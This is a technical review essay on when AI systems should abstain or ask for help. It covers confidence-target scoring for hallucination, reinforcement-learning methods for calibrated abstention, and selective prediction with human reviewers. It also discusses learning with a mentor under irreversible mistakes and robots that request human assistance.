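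"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence target t in the instructions and use the scoring rule described earlier: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. Others had already penalized errors, mostly in specialized tests whose instructions didn't state the penalty. When the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily scores best if the penalty is small, and one that abstains readily scores best if it is large. If the instructions state the target, a single model can adjust when it abstains and score best at every target.

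The 2025 preprint suggests confidence targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The penalty for the 0.75 target should be 3, because a penalty of 2 puts the break-even confidence at only two thirds. A model with a confidence of 0.7 would gain 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points on average by answering instead of abstaining as instructed.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the 2026 version of the proposal has no penalties: a correct answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t, the target confidence. The incentives are the same as in the earlier version, because each new score is t plus (1 − t) times the old one. With a target of 0.75, a model that always abstains scores 0.75, and a model has to be right on more than three quarters of the questions it answers to beat that. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models this way. All four abstained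 more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

### Models that keep answering

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to the stakes. They tested ten models, most of them from 2025, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and stated a penalty for errors that ranged up to 100 points.

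The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the models also kept answering almost every question. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 0.67 on Humanity's Last Exam. An answer with that confidence has an expected score of 0.67 − 0.33 × 10 = −2.6, compared with 0 for abstaining. At penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-mini's decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence on only 26 percent of questions.

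Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then made the decision for the models by comparing each stated confidence with the break-even value. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The other nine models also improved, but none reached zero, the score for always abstaining.

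The outside threshold fell short because the stated confidences were far too high. On this test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points across models. An outside threshold corrects a model's failure to act on its confidence, but not its overconfidence.

### How confidence can drive abstention anyway

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain much better than their difficulty or wording did. At a confidence of about 0.77,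 it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

To test whether confidence causes the decision to answer or abstain, the researchers intervened inside a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its internal activity over 25 questions where its confidence was high, and separately over 25 where it was low. On 500 other questions, they pushed its activity along the difference between the two averages. Without a push, the model abstained on 28 percent of questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5 percent, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7 percent.

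This shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but it may not be confidence in the answer alone. Kumaran and colleagues classed a question as high-confidence if the best answer's probability was well above that of the abstention option, so the direction may partly represent a readiness to abstain. The GPT-4o results don't have this problem, because the researchers measured its confidence before offering the abstention option.

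GPT-4o also abstained on many questions it could have answered. Its accuracy rose only from 64 percent on all questions to 69 percent on those it chose to answer. Judging by its first answers, it would have been right on roughly 60 percent of the questions it declined. The prompt probably contributed, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

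A model's confidence can determine which questions it declines even if the stated penalty for a wrong answer has no effect on how many it declines. Suppose a model's confidence on three questions is 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6, and the wording of the prompt leads it to abstain below 0.77. It answers the first two and declines the third. If a researcher raises its confidence on the third question to 0.85, it answers that one too, so confidence causes the decision. If the user then raises the penalty from 1 to 19, the model should raise its cutoff from 0.5 to 0.95. But if it uses 0.77 in both cases, it makes the same three decisions at both penalties.

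The two experiments also gave different instructions. Wang and colleagues stated a penalty, which a model has to convert into a threshold. In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold directly as a percentage, and GPT-4o abstained more as it rose, but followed it only loosely. When its confidence was 80 percent, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a stated threshold of only 46 percent. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47 percent of questions at a threshold of 10 percent. With four options, the most likely one always has at least a 25 percent chance of being right, so a model that followed a 10 percent threshold would never abstain.

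The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent. Kumaran and colleagues had to try 20 rewordings to find a better one. They also left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions. Their conclusions therefore apply to models that abstain readily under a suitable prompt.

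Moon measured the effect of wording separately from the effect of the threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20 percent of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase it.

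Without the line, the higher target reduced abstention by 5.5 points. In the worst case, a model made inconsistent decisions on 40 percent of the questions. For instance, it declined a question at a low target and answered it at a higher one, which no fixed confidence could produce under the stated rule.

Moon then gave the small models a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the target, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, they averaged 0.04. Poor self-knowledge therefore can't fully explain their behavior. Kumaran and colleagues tested much larger models, which may be why those models responded better.

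To tell whether a model is following the threshold, its owner has to ask the same questions at several thresholds, because frequent abstention alone isn't enough evidence. The owner has to check that the model answers fewer questions as the threshold rises and never answers one it declined at a lower threshold.

### Why training on varying targets failed

If prompting isn't enough, a developer can train the model to follow the target with reinforcement learning. The model generates several responses to a question, each response gets a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. TruthRL, one such method, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which trains the model to a single target of 0.5. Another, Reinforced Hesitation, trains a separate model for each error penalty.

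*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to train a single model to handle every confidence target. Its method, Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT), picks a random target t for each training question, states it in the prompt and penalizes errors by t/(1 − t). But the trained model abstained about equally often whatever the target, and it abstained too much even at a target of 0, where it should always answer. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the noise from training on so many targets at once. Mohamadi and colleagues, who developed Reinforced Hesitation, argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every penalty.

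*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a routine step in the training algorithm. ERT uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

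Suppose the model generates eight responses to a question, of which six are wrong and two are abstentions.

| | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Reward for an abstention | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Wrong answer, after subtracting the average | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Abstention, after subtracting the average | +0.75 | +6.75 |
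| Wrong answer, after dividing as well | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Abstention, after dividing as well | +1.73 | +1.73 |

The penalty and the standard deviation are both nine times as large at the higher target, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Training then pushes the model equally hard toward abstaining at both targets. The same thing happens in any group with exactly two kinds of outcome, such as correct and wrong answers. If all eight responses have the same outcome, the model learns nothing from the group.

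A group with all three outcomes still carries information about the target. With four correct answers, two errors and two abstentions, the average reward is 0.25 at a target of 0.5 and −1.75 at a target of 0.9. An abstention earns 0, which is below average at the lower target and above average at the higher one, so training correctly discourages abstention in the first case and encourages it in the second. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. Generating 16 responses per question instead of 8 didn't solve the problem.

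Their method, RLEC, drops the division by the standard deviation. The penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so without the division, a few groups with high targets can dominate training and make it unstable. To prevent this, He and colleagues multiply all rewards for a target t by (1 − t)^b. The factor is the same for every response in the group, so the break-even confidence is still t.

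At b = 0, the rewards are the original ones. At b = 1, they are 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for an error and 0 for an abstention. Training is more stable with these rewards, but they differ much less between targets. As the target rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the difference in reward between an error and an abstention grows only from 0.5 to 0.9, instead of from 1 to 9. When He and colleagues kept b at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets, but its abstention rate fluctuated widely. When they kept b at 1, it hardly distinguished them. RLEC raises b gradually from 0 to 1 so that the model learns the difference early in training and becomes more stable later.

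### Did the trained model meet its targets?

He and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions and tested it on eight sets of mathematics, science and factual questions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. Models trained with ERT or TruthRL barely changed with the target.

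The model responded to the target but missed the highest one, 0.9, where about 19 percent of its answers were wrong instead of at most 10 percent. The shortfall was concentrated in factual questions. The model met every target on school mathematics, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the target. It got only about 5 percent of these questions right when it had to answer them all, so at high targets it should have declined nearly every one. Its average score on this set was below zero, so it would have done better by always abstaining.

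A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, came closer to the accuracy specified in the prompt. When He and colleagues pooled all the test questions, its average shortfall over ten targets was only 0.1 percentage points, so it can't have fallen short of any single target by more than about 1.5 points. But many of the pooled questions came from the easier sets, and when each of the eight sets counted equally, the average shortfall was 8.3 points. A user who asks mostly obscure factual questions will get much lower accuracy than the prompt specifies.

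He and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, so there is also little evidence yet on how reliably their method works. Moon had less success with a different method, training a 7-billion-parameter model on examples labeled with the right decision at each target. After training on two targets, the model didn't respond consistently to others. After training on four, it answered less often as the target rose, but it still failed a test Moon had specified in advance, mainly because its decisions often departed from the rule it had been trained on.

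### Leaving the decision to another program

After ERT failed, Wu and colleagues trained the model to state a confidence p with every answer instead of asking it to follow a target. An outside program withheld the answer if p was below the user's threshold. One of their reward rules gives 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for an error. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when p equals q. The rule therefore encourages accurate confidence without anyone having to choose a target during training.

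He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR, a method that uses the same reward rule. They scored both with the b = 1 rewards, averaged over all targets, and weighted each set of questions equally. RLCR did better with the smaller model (0.173 to 0.153), and RLEC did better with the larger one (0.188 to 0.146). RLCR gave coarse control because its model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.81 and 0.89 lead to identical decisions. RLEC's abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the target increased in steps of 0.01.

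The outside program can also evaluate the answers itself. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using a model with 14 billion parameters and thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. When the prompt merely stated the threshold, the model without reinforcement learning answered 79 percent of trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and got 43 percent of those wrong.

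As a baseline, they asked the untrained model whether its own answer was true, calibrated the resulting probability on 500 questions and applied the threshold to it. They then trained a separate answer selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2 to 30.9 percent and cut selective risk from 23.0 to 14.5 percent.

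These averages combine two kinds of improvement. At the 0.65 threshold, the baseline and the selector both answered about 40 percent of questions, but the selector reduced selective risk from 23 to 16 percent. At 0.85, the baseline answered only two of 2,000 questions. The selector answered 21 percent, with a selective risk of 11 percent, within the 15 percent the threshold allows. Both used the same candidate answers, so the gain came entirely from choosing better among them.

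Reinforcement learning gave less clear results. The best of four variants answered 28 percent of the TriviaQA questions with a selective risk of 22 percent, and the variants ranked differently from one training run to another. This may be partly because all four used the b = 1 rewards, with which He and colleagues also had little success. Terven and colleagues note that if every response in a group is an answer rather than an abstention, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes the change. The reinforcement-learning runs also used only 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector. The experiment therefore favors a selector when the budget is small, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't match one.

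The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions that it hadn't trained on. At the 0.65 threshold, only 54 percent of its answers were right, and at 0.85 only 66 percent. Its average score was −0.012, better than the baseline's −0.031 but below the zero earned by always abstaining. Some of the apparent errors were correct answers in unexpected wording. After a partial review by hand, the score rose to −0.004, which is too close to zero to say whether answering was worse than abstaining.

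Moon found a similar problem with an outside threshold. The threshold had a clear advantage at a target of 0.5 when Moon calibrated the confidences on the same kind of questions as the test. When Moon calibrated them on TriviaQA and tested on another dataset, the threshold did worse at a target of 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line to the prompt.

### Rewarding confidence across many questions

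An outside threshold also works only if the model's confidences separate safe answers from doubtful ones. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 600 of 1,000 answers and lower confidences to the rest, and 48 of the 600 are wrong. The error rate for those 600 is 8 percent, so no threshold that accepts them can meet a 5 percent error limit. If the model instead gave 400 of them a confidence of 0.97, with 12 errors, and the other 200 a confidence of 0.82, with 36 errors, a threshold of 0.9 would accept only the 400, giving 40 percent coverage at a 3 percent error rate.

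Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) argue in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that rewards like RLCR's cause the first pattern. Such a reward scores each confidence only by whether its own answer was right, so in practice it pushes confidences toward 0 and 1 and teaches the model little about how its answers compare. Their method, CARE, scores confidences together. It pools 384 answers to 12 questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the largest group of top-ranked answers whose error rate stays within a limit, such as 5 percent. The lowest confidence in that group becomes the threshold.

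CARE then rewards correct answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it, and penalizes the reverse. With a threshold of 0.8, a correct answer given with 0.9 confidence is rewarded and a correct answer given with 0.6 confidence is penalized. The reward and the penalty both grow with the distance from 0.8. CARE repeats this for several error limits and adds a reward for using a wide variety of confidence values.

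Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On three sets of these problems, coverage at a 5 percent error limit averaged 42.4 percent with CARE and 0.8 percent with RLCR, although both versions answered 73.1 percent of the problems correctly. When they trained on questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia and tested on other subjects, coverage rose from 12.3 to 23.6 percent.

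Much of the improvement comes from the comparison across questions. Without the threshold-based rewards, coverage on mathematics was 16.3 percent. Pool size also affected coverage at the 5 percent limit. Coverage was zero when the pool held only the 32 answers to a single question, because the threshold was too unstable. It was also zero with a pool of 5,000 answers, probably because many came from earlier in training and no longer reflected what the model could do.

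The gains were less consistent on Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model from another family. On mathematics, CARE raised its coverage from 0 to only 0.7 percent at the 5 percent limit, but from 0 to 37.7 percent at a 10 percent limit. When CARE was trained on the Wikipedia questions and tested on other subjects, coverage at the 5 percent limit fell from 7.8 to 5.0 percent.

All these coverage figures use the best threshold for the test questions, which Rodriguez and Rohrbach could find only because they knew the right answers. A threshold certified on held-out questions would usually give lower coverage.

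## What happens after an abstention: help, fallback and irreversible mistakes

Even when a system abstains on the right cases, those cases still need a decision. Chow's rule summarizes everything that happens next as a single abstention cost, which depends on who or what takes over. When mistakes are irreversible, a learner may also need help to learn at all.

### Four possible sequels

In an invented example, a delivery robot reaches a road and isn't sure the road is clear. Crossing at the wrong moment causes an average loss of 1,000. If the robot abstains, a remote operator can decide, a simpler controller can take over, the robot can stop, or its request for help can go unanswered.

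| What follows the abstention | Direct cost | Chance of an error anyway | Abstention cost | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator decides | 5 | 1% | 15 | 0.985 |
| A simple controller takes a footbridge | 8 | 0.2% | 10 | 0.99 |
| The robot stops until someone collects it | 40 | 0% | 40 | 0.96 |
| Nobody responds and the parcel is lost | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0.90 |

At a confidence of 0.95, the robot should cross only if the alternative is losing the parcel. The ranking of the other options is sensitive to the operator's error rate. If the operator misjudges 5 percent of doubtful crossings instead of 1 percent, asking costs 55, which is more than stopping costs.

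A fallback controller never has a backlog, but it has to be able to keep the system safe from whatever state it takes over in. Suppose a car's fallback is to brake at 6 meters per second squared. At 30 meters per second, the car needs 75 meters to stop, so an abstention 50 meters before an obstacle comes too late.

The second controller can also be more capable than the first. *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tests a robot-control model, π0.5, that can call another model, Astra, during simulated tasks with a robot arm. The combined system called Astra in 61 of 200 runs, and Astra immediately returned control in 48 of them. Successful runs rose from 191 to 195, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

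Stopping loses at least the value of the unfinished task, and it is safe only in some places, as with the robot on the staircase. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, defines an intervention rate as the average share of time steps on which a robot stops or requests help. The rate is useful alongside the success rate, but it counts a stop and a request equally, although in the example a stop has a cost of 40 and a request has a cost of 15.

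If nobody reviews a case after the classifier abstains, the default outcome applies. If a bank's unread loan applications lapse after a month, for example, abstaining has the same effect and cost as refusing. The classifier then has only two real actions, approving and refusing, and its owner should set a single cutoff between them.

### Reviewers' mistakes and reviewers' time

An owner might estimate a reviewer's error rate by watching the reviewer work without the predictor, which assumes that people decide abstained cases as they would if the predictor didn't exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians.

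Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of an AI model's predictions. The remaining 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction, which the researchers could identify because they knew the correct diagnoses. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also withheld a few correct predictions, which made up about 11 percent of those withheld.

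The table gives the results for the predictions that the system would withhold, nearly all of them wrong.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered less than half of the lost accuracy, although the remaining gap of 7 percentage points wasn't statistically significant. All of the recovery came from clinicians choosing fewer unneeded treatments. They missed as many needed treatments after an abstention as after seeing predictions that were usually wrong, and significantly more than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatments may be the more harmful error for these patients.

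These figures change the abstention cost. If reviews were free and all errors equally bad, a reviewer error rate of 38 percent would give a confidence threshold of 0.62. At 45 percent, the threshold would fall to 0.55, so the model should answer more often.

One possible explanation is that when the model gave no prediction about a disease, clinicians assumed the patient didn't have it. They had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean this, but they may not have fully understood it. Among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with 2 points higher among those who had. Experience may help, but the two groups also differed in age and training, and the study was too small to compare them formally.

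Reviewers also have limited time, so the cost of a referral depends on how busy they are, as *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out. Suppose a clerk can decide ten files an hour on average, and files arrive at random. A standard queueing formula then gives an average time from arrival to decision of 12 minutes when five files arrive an hour, and of an hour when nine do.

The cost of one more referral rises even faster, because each referral also delays the files behind it. An extra file adds 24 minutes to the applicants' combined waiting time at five arrivals an hour, and about ten hours at nine. If an hour's wait costs $20, the delay costs $8 at the lower rate and $200 at the higher one. If the clerk's time adds $100 and an error still costs $5,000, the threshold should fall from about 0.98 to 0.94 as the office gets busier.

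### Heaven or Hell

In the problems discussed so far, a wrong answer carried a penalty, but the learner could go on to the next case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which the agent can't recover from a wrong choice. It has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

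Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0. Any agent must choose one of the two actions with a probability of at least one half. If that action leads to Hell, the agent loses at least half of the available reward on average. The agent learns from its first step which action leads to Hell, but it can no longer use that information.

Neither optimism nor pessimism solves the problem. An optimistic agent tries an unknown action and may end up in Hell. If a third action keeps the agent where it is for a small reward, a pessimistic agent takes it forever and never reaches Heaven.

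Most theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone regularly resets it to the start. Some methods instead give the agent a policy known to be safe. Others judge the agent only against what was still possible after its earlier errors. By that standard, an agent performs perfectly once an error has left it with only equally bad actions. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, who can show it the right action without the agent having to try the wrong one.

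### A mentor instead of trial and error

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first studied a simpler problem in which the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

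Small risks accumulate when payoffs are multiplied across rounds, but barely change the average. If each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, an agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has a nearly perfect average but only a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

The agent never sees its payoffs, because in practice people observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe minus its own. If the mentor has a 99 percent chance and the agent has a 96 percent chance, the regret is 0.03. The aim is for regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

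The agent also needs some reason to think that advice about one situation applies to another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor's action for input x′ is used for input x, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most

L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. For instance, a treatment that is safe for a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray is probably about as safe for a 3.1-millimeter spot.

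### Why similarity isn't enough

The first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's regret approaches 1 in the worst case. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

In the proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a separate coin toss decides which. The other action is slightly risky, and the risk is greatest in the middle of the section, where the payoff is as low as local generalization allows. The mentor always knows the safe action, but advice about one section gives no information about the others.

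Suppose L is 1, and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 90 percent of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Over 450,000 wrong actions, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

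The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With too few sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million sections, wrong actions would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61 percent chance of getting through.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The mentor in that proof follows a rule with no pattern for the agent to learn. The second theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. It is sufficient that an opponent can force only a limited number of mistakes, or that the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs come from distributions that aren't too concentrated. Real-valued cutoffs meet the second condition but not the first.

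Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both approach zero. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds. When a candidate's action differs from the mentor's, the agent lowers that candidate's weight. In the other rounds, the agent picks a candidate at random according to the weights and looks up that candidate's action.

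Before taking that action, the agent finds the most similar past input for which it asked and the mentor chose the same action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent asks again.

Suppose a mentor chose to monitor a 3-millimeter spot and to operate on a 9-millimeter one, and the agent may act without asking only if the mentor took the same action on a spot within half a millimeter of the new one's size. If the agent plans to monitor a new 3.2-millimeter spot, it may go ahead, because the mentor monitored a spot only 0.2 millimeters smaller. If it plans to operate, it must ask, because the only spot the mentor operated on was 5.8 millimeters larger. The 3-millimeter spot is similar in size, but the mentor only monitored it, so it provides no evidence that operating would be safe.

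The random questions limit how often the agent acts wrongly, and the distance rule limits the damage from each wrong action. With one-dimensional inputs between 0 and 1, L = 1 and a million rounds, the agent asks at random in one round in ten. It also asks whenever the nearest matching case is more than 0.0001 away. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 100 wrong actions, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, so its total regret is about 0.01. With a trillion rounds, it would ask in about 1 percent of them, and its regret would be about 0.0001. Total regret can fall as the number of rounds grows because an agent with more rounds ahead uses a stricter distance limit from the start.

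The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent that faithfully copies a reckless mentor has no regret. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that lack a mentor who is almost always safe. In the example, the mentor also has to answer 100,000 questions without ever tiring or falling behind.

### When actions have lasting consequences

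In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of inputs. The 2025 paper, revised in 2026, extends the approach to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states and no resets, where the agent and the mentor can reach different states because they act differently. Regret is the total reward the mentor would earn on its own path minus the total reward the agent earns on its path. If the mentor reaches a good state ("Heaven") and the agent a bad one ("Hell"), regret grows with every later step.

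The proof treats a wrong turn as a kind of catastrophe. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a wrong turn can reduce the total reward over T steps by at most about T. An agent whose total risk of wrong turns approaches zero therefore loses much less than T on average. The algorithm again asks for help when the nearest matching case is too far away, and it can do this without observing any rewards.

For states described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as

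T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The exponent is below 1, so the average loss per step and the rate of asking both approach zero. But when n is large, the exponent is barely below 1. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for n = 1 is about 32,000, or 3 percent of the steps. For n = 10, it is about 534,000. With that bound, the agent could ask the mentor on more than half of all steps and still lose more than half of the maximum reward. The bound for n = 10 would fall to 3 percent only after about 10³³ steps.

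These are upper limits, and an actual agent may do far better. But covering a ten-dimensional space with familiar cases takes an enormous number of them. Plaut and colleagues suggest starting the agent with existing data, so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how far a new state is from earlier ones. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem.

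### Robots that ask for help

Robotics researchers have tested less demanding ways of deciding when a robot should ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses a language model to plan a robot's next step. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one.

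In KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible steps for a robot, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold, which the researchers set by conformal prediction on 400 labeled scenarios. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person, who picks an option or halts the operation.

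In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo asked for help in 67 percent of trials and completed 76 percent of its tasks, compared with 51 percent when it never asked. With a simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a set total, the robot succeeded almost as often but asked for help in 81 percent of trials. In a harder test, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps according to a person's partly unstated preferences. Help raised its success rate from 38 to 74 percent, but the arm asked at least once in 92 percent of trials.

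KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the person answers correctly. The robot's questions help it choose a plan, but they don't prevent mistakes in carrying it out, such as dropping a bowl. In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan in 87 percent of trials, above the target of 85 percent, but it failed to carry out some of those plans.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address this by giving the robot two ways to get help. Their system generates ten possible movement sequences, predicts the result of each and has a vision-language model compare the results with the instruction. "None of the above" is also an option, and a conformal threshold again determines which options remain. If only one movement sequence remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, a person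 takes over the controls, and the robot later trains on the corrections.

The researchers had a real robot arm put a cup into one of two bins, following 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. With ambiguous instructions, an earlier system that was not calibrated and did not ask questions succeeded in 50 percent of trials and did the wrong thing in 40 percent. The new system succeeded in 65 percent and did the wrong thing in 10 percent. In the other 25 percent, it correctly called for a person to take over.

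After training on the corrections, the robot succeeded in 80 percent of the ambiguous trials and no longer called for a takeover. But the number of trials in which it did the wrong thing rose from two to four, or 20 percent. With so few trials, the increase may be chance, but the success rate alone would not show it.

People intervened on about 6 percent of time steps with this system, compared with 10 percent when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16 percent when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. But Yuan and colleagues count each question as one time step, no matter how long the person takes to read and answer it.

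More help usually means more success, so a fair test has to separate the benefit of the help from the benefit of knowing when to ask. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulation. Its system, R2-VLA, predicts how far a robot arm's next action will be from an expert's and asks the expert for help when the predicted gap is too large. In the control condition, the robot asks equally often but at random moments.

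| Averaged over four groups of tasks | Share of decisions made by the expert | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 62.8% |
| Asks at random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| Asks when predicted error is high | 49.0% | 72.0% |

Asking for help at random moments gave less than a third of the improvement, and in one group of tasks it lowered the success rate from 72.0 to 70.8 percent. Good timing therefore accounts for most of the benefit, but the robot still needed the expert for half of its decisions. The expert was another trained controller. A person in that role would have to choose every second action, which is close to operating the robot directly.

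On the longest tasks, the expert made 66 percent of the decisions, and the robot still failed more than half the time. The results don't show whether this was because a few bad actions were enough to ruin a task or because the expert often failed too.

R2-VLA also stores the expert's corrections and uses them in similar situations. Over successive rounds, the robot asked for help less often and succeeded more often. But each update changes the robot's behavior, so Liu and colleagues have to set the threshold again using new tasks. They run those tasks at every candidate threshold with the expert on call. The reported rates of asking for help don't include the help given during these runs.
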